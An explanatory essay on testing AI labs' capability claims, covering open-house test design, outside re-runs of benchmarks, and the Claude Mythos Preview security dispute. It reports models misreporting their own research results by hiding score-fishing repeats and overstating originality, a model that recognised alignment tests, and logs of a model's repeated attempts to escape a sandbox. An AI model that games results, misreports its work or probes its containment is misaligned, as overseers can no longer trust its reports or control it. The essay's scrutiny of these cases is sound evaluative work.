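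3. A third party removes tasks that nobody could score, publishes its reasons, and draws a random sample from the rest.
4. Each visitor writes down a prediction before the model starts.
5. The model gets one attempt at each task, without human help, and the third party keeps a log of every attempt.
6. The third party publishes all the results, failures included, and the lab has no power to stop it.

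The lab should be able to halt the event only for reasons it has listed in advance, such as a power failure. The board at Old Dalby had a similar rule, since it could use magnets to stop the train before the impact but couldn't undo a bad result.

Suppose the lab from the earlier example, which claims that its model finishes 80% of a certain kind of software task, holds an open house on these terms, and the model completes 45 of 60 tasks, or 75%. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100, runs from about 63% to 84%, which includes the 80% that the lab claimed.

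A video is much weaker evidence. If a system succeeds only 30% of the time, a film crew that records ten takes has a 97% chance of getting at least one success, because the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The next table shows how far each kind of evidence should move a doubter who gives the 80% claim a probability of 0.30 and believes that, if the claim is false, the true success rate is the one in the second column.

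| What the doubter sees | True rate if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film of one success, which may be the best of ten takes | 30% | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| One live success on a task drawn at random | 30% | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| 45 successes on 60 tasks drawn at random | 60% | 12.8 | 0.85 |
| 45 successes on 60 tasks drawn at random | 70% | 0.93 | 0.28 |

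A single live attempt at an unseen task is much stronger evidence than a film, though the film may look more impressive. Sixty attempts practically rule out a success rate of 30% and are strong evidence against 60%, but they can't distinguish 80% from 70%. Reducing the margin of error to five percentage points would take about 290 tasks. That is a lot for one evening, but a lab can run many copies of a model at once, and visitors don't have to watch them all.

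The lab could also set a pass mark and promise customers refunds if the model misses it. If the mark were 42 successes out of 60, a model with a true success rate of 80% would pass about 98% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 60% would pass only about 7% of the time. The promise would be a costly signal because a lab with the weaker model would usually have to pay the refunds.

These calculations apply only to the tasks in the visitors' pool. The pool may be too easy if the lab invites mostly friends, and if critics submit trick questions, a low score will be a poor guide to how the model handles a customer's daily work. Publishing the whole pool would let outsiders judge whether the tasks were reasonable. Tasks from the same visitor also tend to resemble one another, so 60 tasks from 12 people provide less information than 60 from 60 people. Some claims don't suit a public event.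 A lab can't invite strangers to test whether its model helps with weapons, and evaluators working inside the company will see failures that visitors wouldn't.

### What changes people's minds

Visitors may learn little from even a well-designed event if they only watch. *Classroom Demonstrations* (2002) found that science students who watched a demonstration and heard it explained understood the concept no better than students who hadn't seen it, though students tend to rate demonstrations among the most interesting parts of a course. Students who first predicted the result did understand more. This is one reason for the fourth rule above, and an argument about experts provides a stronger one.

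Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who considers human extinction from AI a serious risk, has pointed out that an expert can call any demonstration unsurprising. Programs follow their code, so someone who knows the code and the training data can always say afterwards that the system was bound to behave as it did. If nothing surprising happened, the expert has no reason to change her mind. Byrnes answers that such demonstrations are meant for people who would have predicted a different result, and that they work best alongside real quotations from people whose claims they disprove. The expert may also be fooling herself, since almost any result looks obvious in hindsight.

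One critic said Byrnes's description of the unmoved expert fit him. He said that no number of demonstrations in which an AI pursues the goal someone gave it would worry him, but he named other results that would. Another critic thought the existing demonstrations were too weak, arguing that a person who laughs at a handgun's blueprint will stop laughing when the gun shoots an apple. Byrnes agreed that stronger demonstrations would persuade some people, but said that others doubt the danger because they trust companies and governments never to switch on a deadly system, and that only a real disaster could refute them.

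Byrnes's objection is a good one when the claim is about danger, because a demonstration is then one step in a long argument and the expert may disagree with a different step. The objection is weaker against a capability claim. If an expert predicts that the model will solve 20% of the tasks and it solves 75%, she can't call the result obvious. She is right to be unmoved if she predicted 75%, because she already believed the claim.

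Hardly anyone has measured how public events about AI affect their audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI might wipe out humanity, then discussed objections with the audience and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, rose from 50% to 70%.

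That jump exaggerates the change, because people chose between seven broad ranges and a fairly small number of them could push the median up a whole range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This fits Byrnes's expectation that experts are hard to surprise, but two people are very weak evidence.

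The survey had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have raised their answers to be polite to the speaker, or because they had spent an hour in a room full of worried people. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift, but that figure only compares a real tendency to move upwards with chance, and politeness would produce the same tendency. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. The audience heard arguments about AI but didn't watch a system do anything, so the result is only a loose guide to what an open house would achieve. A lab holding an open house could get better evidence at little extra cost by seeking twice as many applicants as it had seats, assigning the seats by lottery, and surveying both groups a month later.

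The delay matters because people can stay impressed after forgetting the details. Pfänder, de Rouilhan and Mercier, in *Trusting but forgetting impressive science*, propose that people trust scientists because scientific findings once impressed them, and that this trust remains after they forget the findings. Two experiments with 696 people in the UK support this. If AI labs benefit in the same way, a visitor might keep a higher opinion of a company's competence long after she has forgotten the score. But an edited video could leave the same impression as an honest test, and people can think a company competent without trusting it.

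Most people will never attend a public demonstration, so they have to decide whether to believe those who did. In December 2024 Will Duffy, a pastor from Colorado, took several well-known flat-earthers to Antarctica to see the midnight sun, which most flat-earth theories can't explain. The visitors all conceded that the sun stayed up for 24 hours. Some gave up their belief, including one who had run a popular flat-earth video channel, while others thought they could still explain the midnight sun on a flat earth. The trip barely changed the views of the wider flat-earth community, whose members examined the camera angles for signs of a hoax and decided that the people who had changed their minds were plants.

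Flat-earthers are an extreme case, and most people who doubt AI companies have much better reasons. But any well-known critic who visits a lab and comes away impressed risks the same accusation, and the lab's hospitality will make it sound plausible. Robert Boyle faced a milder version of this problem in the 17th century, when few people could see his air pump. He described his experiments, including the failures, in enough detail that readers could picture them. Historians of science call this virtual witnessing. A full log of an open house would do the same for doubters who did not attend. The lab could go further than Boyle by letting them submit tasks from home and by using a model that is already on sale, so that anyone who suspects a hoax can rerun the same tasks.

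## What happened when outsiders re-ran the companies' tests

Outsiders who repeat an AI company's published test often get a lower score. This happened with two prominent claims of 2025, OpenAI's result on a mathematics benchmark and Meta's rank on a public leaderboard. There is no good evidence that either company made up its result. Both had tested a version of the model that the public couldn't get, and OpenAI had probably also given its model more computing time. Misled customers may not care whether a score was invented or came from a different version, but people who know these common causes can judge how much to discount the next score.

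### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, unpublished so that no model could have been trained on the answers. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models such as GPT-4 scored below 2%. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%.

Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and it didn't yet explain what OpenAI had received in return. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was funding the benchmark. Epoch set out the terms in January 2025 in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both questions and solutions. Epoch was still preparing a set of 50 whose solutions it would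 withhold. The contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, which OpenAI gave shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch accepted that it could have told contributors an AI company was involved, and should have done so more systematically.

OpenAI had paid for the math test, could see most of the answers, and had run the test itself. It had verbally promised Epoch not to train models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

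OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and within days Epoch reported that it scored about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's possible explanations for OpenAI's higher score. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), allowed more computing time, or used different questions, since an earlier edition of the benchmark had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290.

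The choice of questions probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the 290 problems included those 180, and the released model had solved the same 45 and none of the newer ones, it would still have scored 15.5%. The remaining explanations are differences in the model and its computing budget. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a separate reasoning benchmark, had tested a preview of o3 in December. It later found that the released model was a different, smaller one tuned for chat. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the released model also did significantly worse on ARC Prize's tests.

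OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's. The company had therefore published a fair estimate of the performance customers would get, but news coverage focused on the 25% figure.

The April result is also some evidence against the worst suspicion, that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. A model that had memorised them would have done well even with little computing power, but the released o3 failed about nine problems in ten. Epoch never tested the December version, so the same argument can't be made for it.

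Epoch also found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems themselves, and in June 2026 it corrected 135 and removed 12 more, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. After the corrections, scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to a summary in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Both of o3's scores were therefore probably too low, but the errors don't explain the gap between them, because both testers used flawed problems.

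### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had a rating of 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard. The version people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

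LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, which showed the experimental model giving long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered its rank from second to fifth. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters. Meta had used the word "experimental", so an attentive reader could tell that the versions differed, but not by how much.

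Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased model versions to raise its benchmark scores (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder). Meta firmly denied the more serious charge that it had trained on test questions.

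Neighbouring models on LMArena often have nearly equal ratings, so Maverick's fall of 30 places was less serious than it sounds. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch was tracking when Meta released it, a respectable result, though Meta had presented the model as outstanding.

Outside testers also made a mistake. Artificial Analysis first gave Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, a score of 36 on its Intelligence Index. It raised the score to 43 after deciding to accept correct multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", which it had previously marked wrong.

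### How choosing the best variant inflates a score

Meta had also tested many versions of its models on LMArena before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in early 2025, compared with 10 from Google. If a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score will tend to be too high, even if every test is fair.

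Suppose a company has several equally good variants, each with a 70% chance of answering any given question correctly. By chance, some will score above 70% and others below. The table shows the average score of the highest-scoring variant.

| Variants tested | Best score on a 100-question test | Best score on a 1,000-question test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 73% | 71% |
| 5 | 75% | 72% |
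| 10 | 77% | 72% |
| 27 | 79% | 73% |

A company that tries 27 variants on a short test and picks the winner gains nine points without improving anything. Luck adds less on a longer test. The winning variant would average 70% if retested on new questions.

Singh and colleagues checked this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was noise. With noise of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average be rated about 20 points too high.

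LMArena disputed how much this matters. It put the boost at around 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, and said the boost fades as people vote on the released model. That is compatible with the estimate of 20 points, which assumes fewer votes. The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are a poor guide to the size of the effect because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and another gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena also objected that the simulated spread between variants was arbitrary. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard.

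New votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from luck. If the winning variant scored well because voters like longer answers and more formatting, it will keep scoring well. LMArena says private testing helps companies find their best model. That is fair if voters want what customers want, but someone choosing a model for accounting may want something else.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for a footnote to each top score, giving the number of variants the company had tried and how each had scored. Instead, if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The new votes correct for luck in the original score, but a reader still can't tell whether the company tuned the model to the voters.

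### Who marked the Olympiad answers

A computer can't mark a proof against an answer key, so who marks it matters more than in most tests. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI model had scored 35 points out of 42. OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its model's answers, and published the proofs. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, using the same criteria as for the students.

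The threshold for a gold medal that year was exactly 35 points, so losing a single point would have turned either gold into a silver. Google DeepMind's officially marked result was therefore more credible at the time, though any mathematician could re-mark OpenAI's published proofs. The coordinators could judge the finished proofs but couldn't check how much computing power Google DeepMind had used or how many attempts it had discarded.

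The perfect scores companies announced for the 2026 Olympiad depend even more on who marked the answers, because losing one point on any of the six problems would rule out a perfect score.

### GPT-6 Astra's launch figures

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's latest benchmark. The same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%. Both scores were correct, and they differed because of the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize got 62.7% with its standard harness and matched OpenAI's 99.9% with a more powerful one, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

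The lower of two scores may understate what a model can do. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public tasks when the harness was changed. The official harness had deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, which made it harder to carry a plan from one move to the next. For a customer, the more relevant score is the one from a harness like her own.

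Forlini also compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test was 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. The score of a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics test went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. That tier has only 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 points and the initial drop amounts to four problems. Astra's score of 97.6% is equivalent to 40 out of 41.

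OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic. But Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, found that the system card didn't give the number of questions in the false-statement test. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is noise.

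Two weeks later, Astra ranked first overall on Epoch's combined index of many benchmarks with 166 points, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Astra also set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. The record fits what OpenAI had said about Astra's mathematics, but the software result undermines its claim that the model was "state-of-the-art" in software engineering.

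### Why honest figures differ

| Claim | Company's figure | Outside figure | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | Just over 25% | About 10% | A different model, probably with more computing time |
| o3-mini on FrontierMath | 32% | 11% | The tools and settings |
| Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | 2nd place | 32nd place | A version tuned for voters |
| Google DeepMind at the 2025 Olympiad | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42, from official markers | No gap |
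| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% or 99.9% | The harness |

The o3-mini figures come from *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, which attributes OpenAI's 32% to a set-up that let the model run Python code. OpenAI also reported 20% for the same model with eight tries at each problem.

Extra tries can raise a score, just as filming ten takes can make a weak system look good. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and found that it solved 46% of the problems at least once. Such a figure is useful to someone who can tell which answers are correct, for example because a program checks the proof, but one right answer among 32 is not much help to anyone else.

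The computing budget has a similar effect, since models usually do better when they have longer to reason. OpenAI's announcement of Astra gave the highest score at any level of effort. OpenAI's earlier system card for GPT-5.6 was more helpful because it plotted performance at different levels, so customers could look up the one they would pay for. In that card, OpenAI also warned that scores for older models came from recent snapshots and might differ from those in earlier cards. A company may therefore change a model without changing its name, and an outsider who gets a different score six months later may have tested a different system.

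Most of these cases became news because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how large the gap between company and outside scores usually is. Nobody appears to have compared the two systematically across many launches. Someone could do this fairly cheaply by listing every headline score on release day, then testing the released model twice, once with the company's settings and once with a standard set. The first test would show whether the company had reported accurately, and comparing it with the second would show how much the company's settings had helped. Until such a comparison exists, a doubter should treat a headline score as the most a model can do under favourable conditions, and expect less in ordinary use.

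### When the model reports its own results

AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of Epoch AI report a test of how well models can do AI research. They gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. They compared the results with a recent technique by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

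On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement, but it also slowed training. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores at similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the improvement. Fable 5's method did not help at all.

The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, the equivalent of publishing the best of 27 variants. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the trained model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. Both models also overstated how original their methods were.

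This was only one task, and it was a harsh test because it compared the models with a human idea that had worked, when most research ideas don't. Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique, without mentioning its source. The finding about the write-ups matters more for credibility, because a lab that lets its models run experiments and summarise them could publish an inflated figure without any employee intending to. Owen and Bye concluded that people would have to check all of the models' research carefully.

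### Questions that a re-test leaves open

A second team can reproduce a company's score exactly and still learn little about the ability the company advertised. Meta's claim that Scout could handle 10 million tokens of text, for instance, describes how much the model can accept. When Fiction.live tested whether models could follow a story of 120,000 tokens, Scout got 15.6% of the questions right, compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

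Experts can also read too much into an accurate score. After o3's result on FrontierMath, Epoch's lead mathematician expected it to win gold easily at the Olympiad. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that o3-mini, with a similar FrontierMath score, was nowhere near that standard. More recently, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them led its index of benchmarks and Artificial Analysis had ranked Fable 5.2 first. A ranking identifies the best available model, which may still not be good enough for the job.

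Part of the trouble is that testers prefer tasks that are easy to mark. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticises AI research benchmarks for this, and reports two case studies in which agents took on open-ended questions instead. The researchers who had worked on those questions judged the agents' papers and rejected them. Such judgements are slower and more subjective than a benchmark score, so a second team would find them harder to repeat. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

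Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Kahn reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had observed. Meta's own follow-up found early signs that this recognition affected the model's behaviour on a small share of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Meta decided that this was no reason to delay the release. Alignment tests concern conduct, and there is less reason to expect a model to hide its skill at mathematics. But if a model did hide a dangerous ability whenever it recognised a test, an outside team that repeated the company's procedure exactly would get the same reassuring score.

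## Claude Mythos Preview: a disputed claim and the outside checks

Anyone who doubted the scores of o3 or Llama 4 could test the released model. The public couldn't test Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but didn't release to the general public because of its skill at finding and attacking software flaws. People argued about the model, but only Anthropic, its chosen partners and a few testers could use it.

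### What Anthropic claimed and what it kept back

Anthropic claimed a large advance in finding software flaws and in writing exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could do both "in every major operating system and every major web browser" when a user asked it to. They said it had found thousands of serious flaws, almost all without human help after the first prompt. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The run that found it cost under $50, but they added that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because they had paid nearly $20,000 for a thousand runs.

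Software makers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret. This is normal practice in the security industry, but it left readers with only a few worked examples and an estimate. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic calculated that if that rate held, the remaining reports would include more than a thousand critical flaws. But the 198 were not a random sample, because Anthropic sent the contractors the flaws that looked most severe. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the secrecy made some claims "difficult to verify", and published digital fingerprints of some hidden reports so they could later prove they had them.

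Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In June, it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

### The timing and the memory of GPT-2

Critics had seen a lab withhold a model before. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus called this routine "scare, hype, release" and pointed out that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, had helped write OpenAI's announcement.

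On 9 June, only nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that pass sensitive security requests to a weaker model. Eight days earlier, it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, soon after a funding round that reportedly valued it at $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026). Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to sell such models once it had better safeguards, so the release was consistent with its stated plan.

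The GPT-2 comparison is a fair comment on the company's habits, but it is more relevant to how dangerous Mythos Preview is than to what it can do. GPT-2 could write the paragraphs OpenAI said it could, but the feared flood of fake news didn't follow. A reader who finds the precedent convincing has reason to doubt forecasts of catastrophe from Mythos Preview, but much less reason to doubt that it finds flaws.

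Supporters could reply that withholding a model is evidence of its ability, because the lab gives up sales. This evidence is weak, because a lab with a weak model would give up fewer sales. Lending the model to 50 large companies is better evidence. Their engineers would soon have noticed if it didn't work, although their contracts and free credits might have discouraged them from saying so.

### From 72% to 4.4%

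The most disputed number came from a test on Mozilla's Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had found bugs in version 147. Anthropic sorted the resulting crashes into 50 groups and gave each model five attempts per group to turn them into a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts, or 72.4%.

Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, and it repeated the test without them. *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the card, gives the percentages from its charts:

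| Model | Full exploit, all bugs | Full exploit, without the two | Full or partial success, all bugs | Full or partial success, without the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | About 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |

The critics' figure is correct, and it comes from Anthropic. They often add that Mozilla had already fixed the two bugs, but Mozilla had fixed every bug in the test. The two mattered because they were the easiest to exploit. The model could choose which bug to work on, whatever crash it started from, and nearly every attempt ended up using the same two. The 181 successes are closer to two problems solved many times than to 181 separate achievements, and 72% is not the share of Firefox's flaws that Mythos Preview can exploit. A more useful comparison is the number of distinct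 bugs each model could turn into full exploits, which Anthropic counted as four for Mythos Preview and one for Opus 4.6.

Quoting only the fall to 4.4% is misleading too. Without the two bugs, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85% of attempts and produced 11 full exploits, while Opus 4.6 produced practically none.

The day after the announcement, Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the test system had its "sandboxing" turned off. A sandbox is a barrier that stops a hijacked part of a program from reaching the rest of the computer. Anthropic had removed it for the Firefox test, and said so in the system card and a footnote to the launch post. Without the sandbox, the test can't show that the model could take over an ordinary user's machine. Carlini and colleagues described a browser attack that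 got past the sandbox, but they published only fingerprints for their browser attacks.

Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, cited a different result. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a public security benchmark, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which he called "solid incremental progress". Both figures match the system card. But the gain may matter more than it appears, because it cut the failure rate by about half. Epoch AI later suspected that scores were already close to the highest any model could reach, in which case the benchmark can't measure how large the difference between the two models is.

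### Finding a flaw and recognising one

The most effective criticism came from a rival, Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, which sells AI-assisted bug hunting. He took the code containing the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open ones that anyone can download. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, spotted a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had featured prominently. The old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight explained it completely.

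Fort had isolated the faulty function and told the models what it was for. In *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, readers objected that this removed the search, which is most of the work in a program with thousands of files. Fort himself had said that his experiment didn't show that small models could find and exploit the flaw on their own. He argued that a well-designed system can narrow the search, so the model matters less than the software around it.

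Two days after the announcement, Fort published a further test that shows why the search matters. A critic had noticed that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the fixed code. Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version and in 12 of 18 on the fixed one. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, slightly lower than that of the lab's bare announcement in the earlier worked example. If one function in a thousand contains a flaw, a model with these rates would raise more than 650 false alarms for each real one. These rates are only rough estimates, because they come from 18 runs on each version of one function. A system that tests each alarm automatically would remove many of the false ones, but the small model would then not have found the flaw alone.

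Mythos Preview also had some help. One copy of the model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain bugs, and Anthropic's software then told each of the other copies to concentrate on a different file. But unlike the models in Fort's experiment, Mythos Preview did the ranking itself, could run the program to test its guesses, and had no assurance that there was anything to find. AISLE's own products had been finding real flaws in well-tested software for months before Mythos Preview, which supports Fort's argument better than his experiment does.

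### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute had access to the model and has no product to sell, though it depends on Anthropic's cooperation to test unreleased models. Its April report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, gives a success rate of 73% on expert-level security exercises that no model could complete a year earlier. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

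The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Anthropic's system card contains similar results from unnamed testers. In their tests, the model found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

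Some people then noticed that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in late April, did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests, and no wave of attacks had followed. The explanation was again a difference between versions. Those tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic's partners had, which this time made the company's claim look too high. In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version, which finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that GPT-5.5 finished the company network in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, chance could easily produce a gap between three and six, so the comparison needed more data.

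### What maintainers made of the reports

Maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, have to read each report and fix the bugs that are real. Their view of AI had begun to change before the announcement. In late March, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, told Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight*, that AI-written reports had become useful and that he couldn't explain why. Mythos Preview can't explain all of the change, which both its critics and its admirers noticed that spring.

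Mozilla, which was working with Anthropic and had early access to the model, gave the most favourable and most detailed account. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the model found 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150, and that Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Critics had noted that the official advisory credited Claude with only three entries, according to Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026). Mozilla explained that it groups bugs found by its own staff into a few collective entries, and that the three came from an earlier batch that Anthropic had sent.

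More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and a company wouldn't assign that many people to imaginary bugs to please a partner. Mozilla also published 12 of the bug reports months earlier than usual so that others could judge them. But it credited its own improved software as well as better models, and it had already found many flaws with Opus 4.6. It doesn't normally check whether a high-severity bug is exploitable in practice, and most such bugs can't compromise Firefox on their own. The logs also contained repeated failed attempts by the model to escape the sandbox by a route that Mozilla had closed in an earlier redesign.

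Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, had the opposite experience. Anthropic's programme offered him access to the model through the Linux Foundation, and he signed a contract but never got access. Someone else ran the model on curl and sent him the results. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that he had expected a long list and got five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, which was of low severity. He concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

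He said that curl was only one project, that the scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any false alarms, and that AI tools in general were far better than the older kind. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy bugs were gone. This only partly defends Mythos Preview. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE found six of the 18 flaws curl disclosed in June, while Mythos Preview found one. A single scan by someone new to the project may have missed flaws that a specialised tool, used continually, could find.

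### Partners' results and Epoch AI's assessment

In late May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than it expected from human testers. XBOW, a security company, called Mythos Preview a "significant step up" on its own benchmark. These companies know their systems better than any outside evaluator could, but they got their access from Anthropic, and several sell security services and benefit from public alarm. Amazon, another partner that praised the model, takes a share of Anthropic's sales through its cloud business.

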